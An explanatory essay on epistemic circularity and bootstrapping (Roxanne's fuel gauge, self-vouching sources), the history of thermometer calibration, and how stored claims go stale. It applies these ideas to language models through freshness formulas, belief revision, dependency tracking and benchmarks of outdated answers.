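The operator had a dipstick. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has nothing but her fuel gauge. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no reason to think so. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out her reasoning:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
3. So on this occasion the gauge was right.
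4. She repeats this on many occasions, and the gauge is right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

A gauge that gave one of five possible readings at random would match the tank's actual level ten days in a row about once in ten million tries, so ten real matches would be strong evidence that the gauge is reliable. But Roxanne never looked in the tank, so she would have recorded ten matches even with a random gauge. Her perfect record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of reliability. Concluding that a source is reliable from its own reports is called bootstrapping.

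Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but philosophers disagree about where she goes wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the discussion to William Alston, who named this kind of circularity. Anyone who defends the premises of such an argument long enough has to appeal to its conclusion, though, unlike in an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion isn't one of the premises. Alston argued that such reasoning can still justify its conclusion if the source it relies on is in fact reliable. But he thought it couldn't help anyone tell good sources from bad, because a crystal-ball gazer can use it just as well.

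Vogel took the case to refute process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that theory, each of Roxanne's steps seems justified, yet she plainly gains no knowledge of the gauge's reliability. Stewart Cohen thought the same problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable. For example, someone who sees a red table might infer that it isn't a white table under red light. The conclusion follows, but a glance at the table doesn't seem nearly enough to rule out trick lighting.

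Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes the gauge about the fuel without any right to. In his view, there is nothing specially wrong with using a doubtful source to judge itself. Once she is allowed her belief about the fuel, he argues, her later steps are hard to block. If she justifiably believes that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly stay neutral on whether the gauge was right. If she believes that it was right ten times out of ten, she can hardly stay neutral on whether it is reliable.

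Barnett's positive rule uses the source's expected reliability, the average of its possible reliabilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$ER = \sum_n n \, P(\text{reliability} = n)$$

Take a simpler gauge that shows only "high" or "low". It is either always right or right half the time, with equal probability. Its expected reliability is $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.75$, so if high and low levels are equally likely, a driver should be 75 per cent confident in each reading. After ten readings, the chance that all ten were right is

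$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} \approx 50.05\%,$$

and the chance that the gauge is perfect is still 50 per cent. A driver who treated every reading as certain would count ten successes out of ten and raise that chance to 99.9 per cent. All of the increase comes from the extra 25 points of confidence that the driver added to each reading without evidence.

Barnett's diagnosis leads to a regress, because if every source needs earlier support, so does whatever provides that support. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* describes three unwelcome options. We can accept that Roxanne's reasoning gives her knowledge, deny that people always know the obvious consequences of what they know, or require prior knowledge of every source's reliability and end up knowing nothing.

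A driver can also read a fuel gauge more critically. If the needle rises during a long drive with no stop for fuel, something is wrong with the gauge. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that using a witness's own testimony to judge the witness can be harmless when the testimony is rich and the listener is critical. The driver can be critical because they know that engines burn fuel, which they didn't learn from the gauge.

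### A source that vouches for itself

Barnett contrasts Roxanne with Raymond, who visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it. Barnett calls this self-verification. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, it can give a negative result, since a fool will say "no" half the time.

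A "yes" can therefore be weak evidence. Suppose another visitor, Carol, knows that islander A is either a knight or a fool, with equal probability, and that the same is true of islander B. If A says that B is a knight, the probability that B is one rises from 1/2 to A's expected reliability, 3/4. If A says "I am a knight", Bayes' theorem gives less:

$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

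A is exactly as reliable about A as about B. A fool can wrongly say that another person is a knight or wrongly say that they aren't, but the only mistake he can make about whether he himself is a knight is to say that he is.

Even this small gain disappears when knaves are as likely as knights. If A is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, a "yes" changes the three probabilities from 1/3 each to 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, but A's expected reliability is still one half. Thomas Reid said in the eighteenth century that it would be ridiculous to settle a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest. Keith DeRose replied that using a faculty to check itself has some value because the faculty could also indicate that it was unreliable. Barnett agrees, but thinks the evidence is usually too weak to justify belief, and no help at all against a source that may be systematically wrong.

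### Asking a model whether it is reliable

A user who asks a chatbot "Are your medical answers reliable?" is in Raymond's position. How a model describes itself depends on the text it was trained on and on how its developers trained it to respond, and these can be similar for reliable and unreliable models. If 95 per cent of reliable models and 85 per cent of unreliable ones would answer "yes", a "yes" raises the probability that the model is reliable from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

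The experiments on self-checking found that some models rate their individual answers usefully. Researchers learned this by comparing the ratings with answer keys that the models hadn't written, just as somebody could have checked Roxanne's gauge with a dipstick. The comparison supports trusting the ratings on questions like those in the experiments, but not on a new subject merely because the model sounds equally sure there.

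Automatic evaluation can involve a similar kind of bootstrapping. Suppose a developer has a model answer 1,000 questions, has the same model write the answer key, and finds that 97 per cent of the answers match. That figure measures the model's consistency, not its accuracy. If the model's answer gives Keller as mayor, its key will too. The procedure is slightly more informative than Roxanne's, because a model's answers can be inconsistent, and a score of 60 per cent would show that many of the answers or key entries were wrong. A high score is much less informative, because a model with stable errors would also get one.

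Having a second model write the answer key would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Melchior makes a related point about thermometers. A person can check one thermometer against another, but if the only evidence that each is accurate comes from the other, concluding that both are accurate is still bootstrapping.

### How anyone could escape the circle

People seem unable to check their own faculties independently either. We test eyesight by looking, memory by remembering and reasoning by reasoning. Ancient sceptics called this the problem of the criterion. We need some established truths to find out which sources are reliable, but we need reliable sources to establish truths.

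Foundationalists have to say which beliefs need no support. Schlick chose momentary confirmations, but he admitted that nobody can build on one, since it is over before anyone can reason from it. Reid chose a principle, and thought we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable. The objection is that common sense is itself a faculty, and if we may rely on it to establish its own reliability, it is hard to say why a guru's followers may not accept the guru's word that he is reliable.

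Coherentists say that beliefs about the world and beliefs about our sources become justified together. James Van Cleve objected that Roxanne can still go through the same steps, and only has to wait until the end for all her beliefs to become justified at once. Davidson gave a different coherentist argument, that an interpreter can work out what people believe only by linking their beliefs to what usually causes them, so most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Even if that is right, it gives no reason to trust a particular belief, such as Roxanne's belief about her tank.

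Reliabilists deny that we need to show that a source is reliable before using it. If eyesight is reliable, our beliefs about what we see are justified, even if nobody has proved that it is reliable. Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, accepts that this permits justified beliefs but objects that it doesn't let us distinguish good practices from bad ones, which is what a person choosing between checkers wants to do. Vogel objects that reliabilism would let Roxanne use her gauge's own readings to establish that the gauge is reliable. Briesen suggests that reliabilists can reject this bootstrapping as an unreliable process, since it would approve broken gauges as readily as working ones. Vogel had objected that any process can be made to count as reliable or unreliable by describing it broadly or narrowly enough. Briesen answers that reliabilists have to solve that problem anyway,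 but concedes that without circular reasoning they may be unable to show that their beliefs are justified.

The fourth reply is that some trust is an entitlement. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared certain propositions to hinges, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. Crispin Wright developed this into the view that people may trust their senses without evidence that they are reliable, because inquiry would otherwise be impossible. Duncan Pritchard objected that this shows only that the assumption is practical. A sceptic can agree that we have to trust our senses and still ask whether they are accurate.

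None of these replies would convince a determined sceptic, and perhaps nothing could. But the sceptic demands that every source be justified at once, which no engineer has to do. An engineer who doubts a gauge can check it with a dipstick, trusting the dipstick and her eyes for now, and test the dipstick later.

Barnett suggests a further distinction, between a person's own faculties and outside sources such as gauges and witnesses. Perhaps we may trust our own faculties without prior evidence, but not outside sources. But a chatbot is an outside source for its user, so any entitlement a model might have to rely on its own stored knowledge doesn't pass to the user.

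### Thermometers without a true thermometer

The people who developed the thermometer had no trustworthy instrument to start from, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To infer temperature from the length of a mercury column, they had to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but measuring that seemed to require a thermometer that already worked.

People first judged temperature by touch. Early instruments, now called thermoscopes, showed whether something was getting hotter or colder but had no numerical scale. People trusted them somewhat because they mostly agreed with how things felt. People could then use thermoscopes to correct the sense they had checked them against. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading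 for it, and people trusted that reading over their hands.

A thermometer's numerical scale required fixed points, temperatures that are always the same. The boiling point of water was meant to be one of them, but even a rough thermometer could show that it varied. Jean-André De Luc spent weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached about 112°C before it boiled. The temperature of the steam above boiling water was steadier, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using steam at a standard air pressure as the fixed point.

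Two fixed points still don't determine a thermometer's readings between them. If makers mark 0 and 100 on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, and divide each scale evenly, the alcohol one will read about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100, which he expected to produce water at 50. The mercury thermometer came closest. But he was assuming that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, and nobody could test that without a thermometer, which is the problem Duhem described a century later.

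In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree, because a thing has only one temperature at a time. He made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass, and at high temperatures they disagreed by several degrees. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so he adopted the air thermometer as his standard.

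Regnault compared instruments only with one another, as in the case of Melchior's two thermometers. The crucial difference from Roxanne's procedure is that Regnault's instruments could fail the test, and the mercury ones did. He could rule out errors that varied between instruments but not an error that all air thermometers shared, so agreement was necessary for accuracy but didn't prove it.

Later work removed some of that remaining doubt. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then forced gases through a porous plug and measured the slight change in temperature to estimate how far a real gas thermometer departs from the new scale. They took those measurements with ordinary thermometers, which were accurate enough to use in estimating their own errors because the corrections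 were small.

Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each stage uses a standard that nobody has fully justified to build a better one, which may then correct the first. A critic could say that physicists only reached a more coherent system, since nobody ever compared a reading with a temperature known by other means. Chang himself measures progress by gains such as precision, consistency and range, not by distance from a known truth. But the physicists did not choose which instruments would agree. Mercury was convenient and had De Luc's support, yet mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass still disagreed.

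### Where the world can overrule stored knowledge

Neurath was right that no check is free of stored knowledge, whether it is made by a person with a thermometer or a program with a sensor. But checks differ in whether their verdicts add information about the world. In a knowledge-only check, the verdict $V$ adds nothing about the world $W$ to the stored knowledge $K$, so $I(W;V \mid K)$ is zero, as in the proof of the data processing inequality. In a world check, the agent also receives an observation $X$ and computes the verdict from $X$ and $K$. Even if the agent interprets $X$ using only stored knowledge, $I(W;V \mid K)$ is greater than zero as long as $X$ depends on $W$ and $V$ depends on $X$.

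A jammed gauge fails the first condition, and an agent that explains away every unwelcome reading fails the second. Quine's point shows that such an agent need not contradict itself. The search for the supposed planet Vulcan came close to this second failure. Astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where to look, and several people reported seeing a planet there, including a country doctor whose sighting Le Verrier accepted. But photographs taken during eclipses in the early twentieth century showed no such planet, although the astronomers who took them relied on much of the same physics.

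A language model with a gauge reading in its prompt may also ignore the reading and answer from its weights. A developer can test for this by changing only the reading, from 65 to 20. If the model still answers that the tank is more than half full, and gives no reason to doubt the gauge, it is answering from stored knowledge. A model that accepts every reading is also unreliable, because it will accept the reading of a jammed gauge. When a reading conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, it is usually better for the model to call for a second observation that would fail for different reasons, as the operator did with the dipstick.

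## Keeping claims true as the world changes

A single check can't show that a claim about the present is still true later. Suppose the gauge and the dipstick both show at noon on Tuesday that the tank is 65 per cent full, and the operator writes in the log that it is more than half full. The entry will look the same at six o'clock even if a pipe burst at two. It remains true that the tank was more than half full at noon on Tuesday, but people reading the log mostly want to know whether it is more than half full now.

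New information can describe the world as it already was or report a change in it, and each calls for a different change to a store of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of someone who knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If she hears that it is a book, she can conclude that there is no magazine. If she hears instead that somebody has since put a book there, she can't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along. Logicians call the first change revision and the second updating. One way to keep them separate is to store each claim with the time at which it holds, so that news about Wednesday does not overwrite a claim about Tuesday.

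The five example claims differ greatly in how fast they can go out of date:

| Claim | What could make an old check out of date | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 23 = 391 | Nothing | Only if the calculation may have been wrong |
| Elizabeth I died in 1603 | Nothing, though new evidence could show that the first check was mistaken | When historians report such evidence |
| Karpowicz's paper reports 31.6 per cent for "fox" | A new version, unless the claim names the version | When a new version appears |
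| J. Keller is the mayor today | An election, a resignation or a death | On handover dates, and after news of a change |
| The tank is now more than half full | Heavy use, a leak or a burst pipe | Every few minutes or hours |

### How long a stored claim stays fresh

Search engines keep copies of web pages, but page owners change the originals without notifying the search engines. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how often such copies match the originals. A copy is fresh while it matches the original, and a collection's freshness is the share of its copies that are fresh.

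Their model assumes that a fact changes at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and that a change is equally likely in the next hour however long ago the last one was. The probability that the fact is still unchanged at time $t$ after a check is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If someone rechecks it at regular intervals of length $I$, its average freshness is the average of that probability over one interval:

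$$\bar F = \frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda I}}{\lambda I}.$$

For a fact that changes once a year on average, the results are:

| Rechecked | Average freshness | Chance that it is still right just before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 63% | 37% |
| Monthly | 96% | 92% |
| Weekly | 99% | 98% |
| Daily | 99.9% | 99.7% |

When checks are much more frequent than changes, the stored claim is wrong about $\lambda I/2$ of the time, so halving the interval halves the time it is wrong. Regular checks also do better than the same number of checks at random times. They keep the yearly fact fresh 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random checks.

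The rate $\lambda$ is a property of the claim, so two claims about the same thing can have different rates. If the water level in a tank changes every minute, "the tank is 65 per cent full" soon becomes false, but "the tank is more than half full" may stay true for weeks. The formula also assumes that every check is correct and that a fact doesn't return to its earlier value.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of random changes by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes fitted the model well. The model fits changes of mayor badly. If every mayor served exactly four years, one check after each handover would keep the claim fresh almost all the time, whereas the formula predicts that a check every four years would keep it fresh 63 per cent of the time. A calendar of handovers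 can therefore replace many checks.

### Spending a fixed number of checks

A system with thousands of stored claims can't check them all every minute. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking every claim equally often always gives better average freshness than checking each in proportion to its rate of change, even though it seems natural to check the fastest-changing facts most.

They explain why with an example of two pages and one check a day. The slow page changes once a day at an unknown moment, and the fast page changes once in each ninth of a day. A midday check of the slow page has a one in two chance of coming after that day's change. If it does, the new copy stays right for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. The fast page offers the same chance, but a new copy stays right for only 1/18 of a day, so the expected gain is 1/36 of a day. Checking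 the slow page is therefore worth nine times as much.

The best policy can leave the fastest item out altogether. In another of their examples, five items change between one and five times a day, and the system can make five checks a day in total:

| Changes per day | Checks per day for the best freshness | Checks per day for the lowest age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
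| 4 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.09 |

The formula gives an average freshness of 31.7 per cent with proportional checking, 36.5 per cent with equal checking and 37.4 per cent with the best schedule. Equal checking therefore achieves most of the best schedule's improvement over proportional checking, without requiring anyone to estimate how fast anything changes.

The last column instead gives the schedule with the lowest age, which is the time since a copy went out of date. A copy that is still right has an age of zero. An unchecked item's age can grow without limit, so this schedule checks the fastest-changing item slightly more often than the others. Freshness treats a copy that has been wrong for a minute the same as one that has been wrong for a year. It also counts every item equally, and *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) reports that weighting pages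 differently substantially changes the best schedule.

A search engine can reasonably stop tracking a page that changes every few seconds, but the town still needs to know the level of its tank. It can read the gauge whenever somebody asks instead of relying on a stored level.

### Dates, sources and triggers

To identify which claims are due for a check, a system needs a record of when and how it got each one. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, object, version and reason behind each claim, together with any checks that earlier revisions left unresolved. The recorded date should be the date of the observation, because an article published this morning may repeat last year's figure.

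A date may still not be enough for a language model. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in which medical advice, law, software or platform rules had been reversed. In 50 of these cases, they gave models the old document and varied only the stated date of the question, so that the document was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. Changing the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. A "valid until" field is therefore worth storing when the end date is known. A mayor's term, for example, has a scheduled end date, although the mayor may resign earlier.

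The old claim should stay in the store with its dates. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a superseded record still correctly answers questions about the past, such as who was mayor last June.

A claim can also be checked between scheduled checks when someone reports a change, a new reading contradicts the claim, or an agent is about to act on it. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) studies notices that websites send when their pages change. Even imperfect notices can save many checks. Suppose a fact changes once a year on average, notices reveal 90 per cent of the changes, and each notice leads to an immediate check. Unannounced changes then come only once in ten years on average, so yearly checks would keep the claim fresh at least 95 per cent of the time instead of 63. False alarms cause unnecessary checks, and if the notice service fails undetected,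 no notices arrive, just as when nothing has changed.

### Withdrawing conclusions when a premise falls

Other claims may depend on the noon reading. The operator might have concluded from it that the town has water for the week, and therefore that nobody needs to start the pump. When the reading goes out of date, both conclusions may be out of date too, even though nobody has contradicted them.

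In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program, a truth maintenance system, that handled this by recording a reason for every claim. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, explains that each reason consists of claims that the system must hold, claims that it must not hold, and a conclusion. For example:

- The system must hold: "the tank was more than half full at noon".
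- The system must not hold: "a pipe has burst since noon".
- Conclusion: "the town has water for the week".

If somebody reports a burst pipe, this reason fails. The system then looks for another reason, such as a neighbouring town's promise to supply water, and withdraws the conclusion only if it finds none. It also doesn't allow circular support. Once the reading is gone, "the town has water for the week" and "nobody needs to start the pump" can't justify each other, even if they fit together well.

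The philosophers Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson approached the problem differently in 1985. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, ignores where beliefs came from and sets out rules for changing a whole set of them. Contraction removes a belief, and expansion adds one. Revision by a claim $p$ removes whatever implies its opposite and then adds $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p,$$

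where $K$ is the set of beliefs, $\div$ is contraction and $+$ is expansion. Contraction by $p$ does not add "not $p$". An operator who learns that the gauge was disconnected at noon should stop believing that the tank is more than half full without starting to believe that it isn't. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines whether models can do this when someone withdraws the evidence for a claim.

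AGM requires the set to lose as little as possible, but that doesn't settle which beliefs to give up. If the dipstick shows 20 per cent, the operator must drop either "the gauge reads 65" or "the gauge works". Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and dropping the lowest-ranked first.

Two people with the same beliefs may also need to change them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob holds the second because he thinks Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her to vote against it. Predicting this difference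 would require a record of their reasons as well as their beliefs.

The most disputed rule in AGM, called recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost with it. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, recovery restores the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, even though the novel was the only source for either. A store that recorded the source of each belief would avoid this mistake.

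Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of reasons takes too much computation. Doyle replied that maintaining a ranking with the same information would take at least as much. Finding the claims affected by a withdrawal now takes very little computation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) did so in under a microsecond for conversations of up to 2,000 turns. It found every affected claim when it had the correct dependencies, but those are hard to obtain.

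Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured what happens without them. In one of their simulated histories, an agent verifies a software library that uses a model signed with a security key. Twenty-two chat sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The user's message mentions only the key, and the next request mentions only the library, so the agent finds its old note that the library passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, and publishes the library.

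An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62 per cent of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. When it could see its entire memory, it still published 25 per cent. Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, stores with each verdict the exact versions it depends on, and marks the verdict as unsettled when any of them fails. With Tether, the agent published 0.3 per cent of such items and made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32 per cent more checks than Tether.

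These figures come from conversations where each dependency appeared alongside the verdict. When the two appeared in separate sessions, Tether often missed the connection, and the share of failed items published rose to between 9.4 and 22.1 per cent. An agent that misses a dependency will remain fully confident in the conclusion that rests on it.

### When the sensor changes too

"The gauge works" is also a stored claim that can go out of date. If the gauge jams once every two years on average and the operator compares it with a dipstick each month, the freshness formula implies that it works about 98 per cent of the time. Reading the gauge every second instead of every hour won't raise that figure, because a jammed gauge gives the same wrong reading each time. The figure will rise only if the operator uses the dipstick more often or the gauge jams less often.

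A program can sometimes detect a fault from the readings alone. The level of a tank in daily use keeps changing, so a gauge that shows exactly 65 all day has probably jammed. Slow drift is harder to detect. If a gauge gains half a point a month, no single reading looks odd, but after two years it reads 12 points too high. Checking it against a dipstick that is only accurate to within 2 points wouldn't reliably reveal the drift in the first few months. A record of every comparison would reveal it sooner, because drift pushes the readings in one direction, unlike random errors, which fall on both sides.

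### Outdated answers from language models

Nobody rechecks the claims stored in a model's weights between training runs. Eighteen months after the training text ends, about 22 per cent of stored facts that change once a year on average would still be current, compared with 69 per cent of those that change every four years on average.

Web search helps with this, but it leaves many errors. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, put questions about fast-changing facts to 13 models, with these results for four of them:

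| Model | Right without search | Right with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

The questions are much harder than everyday ones, and the writers of one set kept revising theirs until leading models failed. Hu and colleagues traced the mistakes of the two best models and found that the most common problem was that a model had found the right evidence but then followed other pages that conflicted with it. Some of those pages were out of date, while others were recent but answered a slightly different question, so always trusting the newest page would not have worked.

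The answer keys had gone out of date as well. Hu and colleagues traced 86 per cent of the errors they found in the keys to changes in the world or the web. Usually the right answer had changed, and sometimes the cited page no longer supported the answer. A test of current knowledge can also become too easy as its answers enter the training text. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, without search, correctly answered 74.3 per cent of questions on an established test of this kind but only 20.5 per cent of newly written questions about the news.

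Models also fail to act on newer evidence that they already have. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a user says something that makes an earlier statement out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked whether the user still cycled, requested a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", or asked for help planning the week's commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2 per cent of its responses correct, compared with 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

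The wording of the request mattered greatly. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, Gemini recognised the change 92 per cent of the time if asked directly, but objected only 30 per cent of the time if the request was worded as if the old fact were still true. Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for a model. It retrieved the new statement in 77.5 per cent of the cases where the request mentioned the old fact. When the request was worded as if that fact were still true, the model responded wrongly 99 per cent of the time, even with the new statement in its input. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) similarly describes agents that act on an old memory although their current input contains the right answer.

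Checking for outdated information when new information arrives seems to work better than waiting until someone asks a question. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that reviews related old entries whenever it receives new information and marks them as current, outdated or unknown. With the same small model, the share of correct responses rose from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from direct questions and prompts containing false assumptions. On ordinary requests, such as planning a commute, the system was right less than half the time.

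### Sliding back after a correction

Sometimes a system adopts a correction and then loses it. For example, 16 agents might each keep a note of who the mayor is and regularly update it from one another's notes. If 14 notes wrongly name Keller and someone corrects one agent's note, that agent may soon read three others, find Keller in all of them and change its own note back.

Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, calculated how many checks such a group needs. The model has 16 records, each right or wrong. An ordinary update picks one record at random, reads three records, also at random, and writes down the majority answer. If a share $x$ of the records is wrong, the probability that the new entry is wrong is

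$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

This is greater than $x$ when more than half the records are wrong, so errors tend to spread, and less than $x$ when fewer than half are wrong, so errors tend to die out. A check writes the true value into a randomly chosen record, and ordinary updates pause until the checks are over.

If 14 records start out wrong, the expected number still wrong after $k$ checks is $14 \times (15/16)^k$. Nine checks bring this to 7.8, just below half the group. The exact probability that the group then ends up entirely right is only 52 per cent, although a calculation based on averages would predict recovery. Raising that probability to 95 per cent takes 23 checks, which leave about three wrong records on average. The number corrected varies because random checks sometimes land on records that are already right. The larger risk comes after the checks, when a few unlucky readings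 can tip an evenly divided group back to the wrong answer.

Gupta makes clear that the figure of 23 depends on some awkward restrictions. A system that could check each record once would need only 16 checks, and one that could copy a verified value into every record would need a single reading. The agents also get no new evidence between checks, choose between only two answers and never receive a false correction. The calculation applies to systems that correct scattered copies one at a time, and their designers would usually do better to change the system than to add more checks.

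Gupta also ran the procedure with two small language models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, making 12 checks among 128 updates. When all the checks came at the start, 11 of the 18 groups of records that GPT-4.1 mini updated ended up completely right and 6 completely wrong, so early corrections did not reliably last. Average results differed between early, late and regularly spaced checks, but with so few groups the differences could have been due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano didn't follow the majority closely enough for the 95 per cent calculation to apply to it.

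### What "continuous" checking means

A system described as checking continuously still checks at intervals, so there is a delay before it detects a change. Suppose the tank is at 70 per cent when a pipe bursts at nine o'clock, and it drains steadily to 20 per cent by noon. It falls below half at 10.12. Hourly readings show 53 per cent at ten and 37 at eleven, so the claim that the tank is at least half full is false for 48 minutes before anyone finds out. Readings every minute would cut the delay to at most a minute, plus the time someone takes to see the alarm. A program that also tracked how fast the level was falling could raise the alarm at ten, before the claim became false.

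More frequent checks cost more, and at some point they cost more than the errors they prevent. If a check costs $c$ and an outdated claim does harm at a rate $h$, the average cost per unit of time is about

$$\frac{c}{I} + \frac{h\lambda I}{2},$$

as long as checks are much more frequent than changes. It is lowest when

$$I = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\lambda}}.$$

If a fact changes once a year, a check costs $2 and an outdated claim costs $50 a day, the best interval between checks is between five and six days. The checks and the remaining errors then cost about $270 a year in total. If the outdated claim cost $5,000 a day, the best interval would be about 13 hours. A hundredfold increase in harm justifies only ten times as many checks, because each additional check prevents less harm than the one before.

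The formula spreads the harm evenly over the time the claim is wrong, but often nearly all of it comes from a single decision, as when an agent publishes a library whose key someone has revoked. The best time to check is then just before that decision, even if the last scheduled check was recent. A fire crew should read the tank's gauge before connecting its hoses. If it can't, it should at least know that its last reading is from noon.
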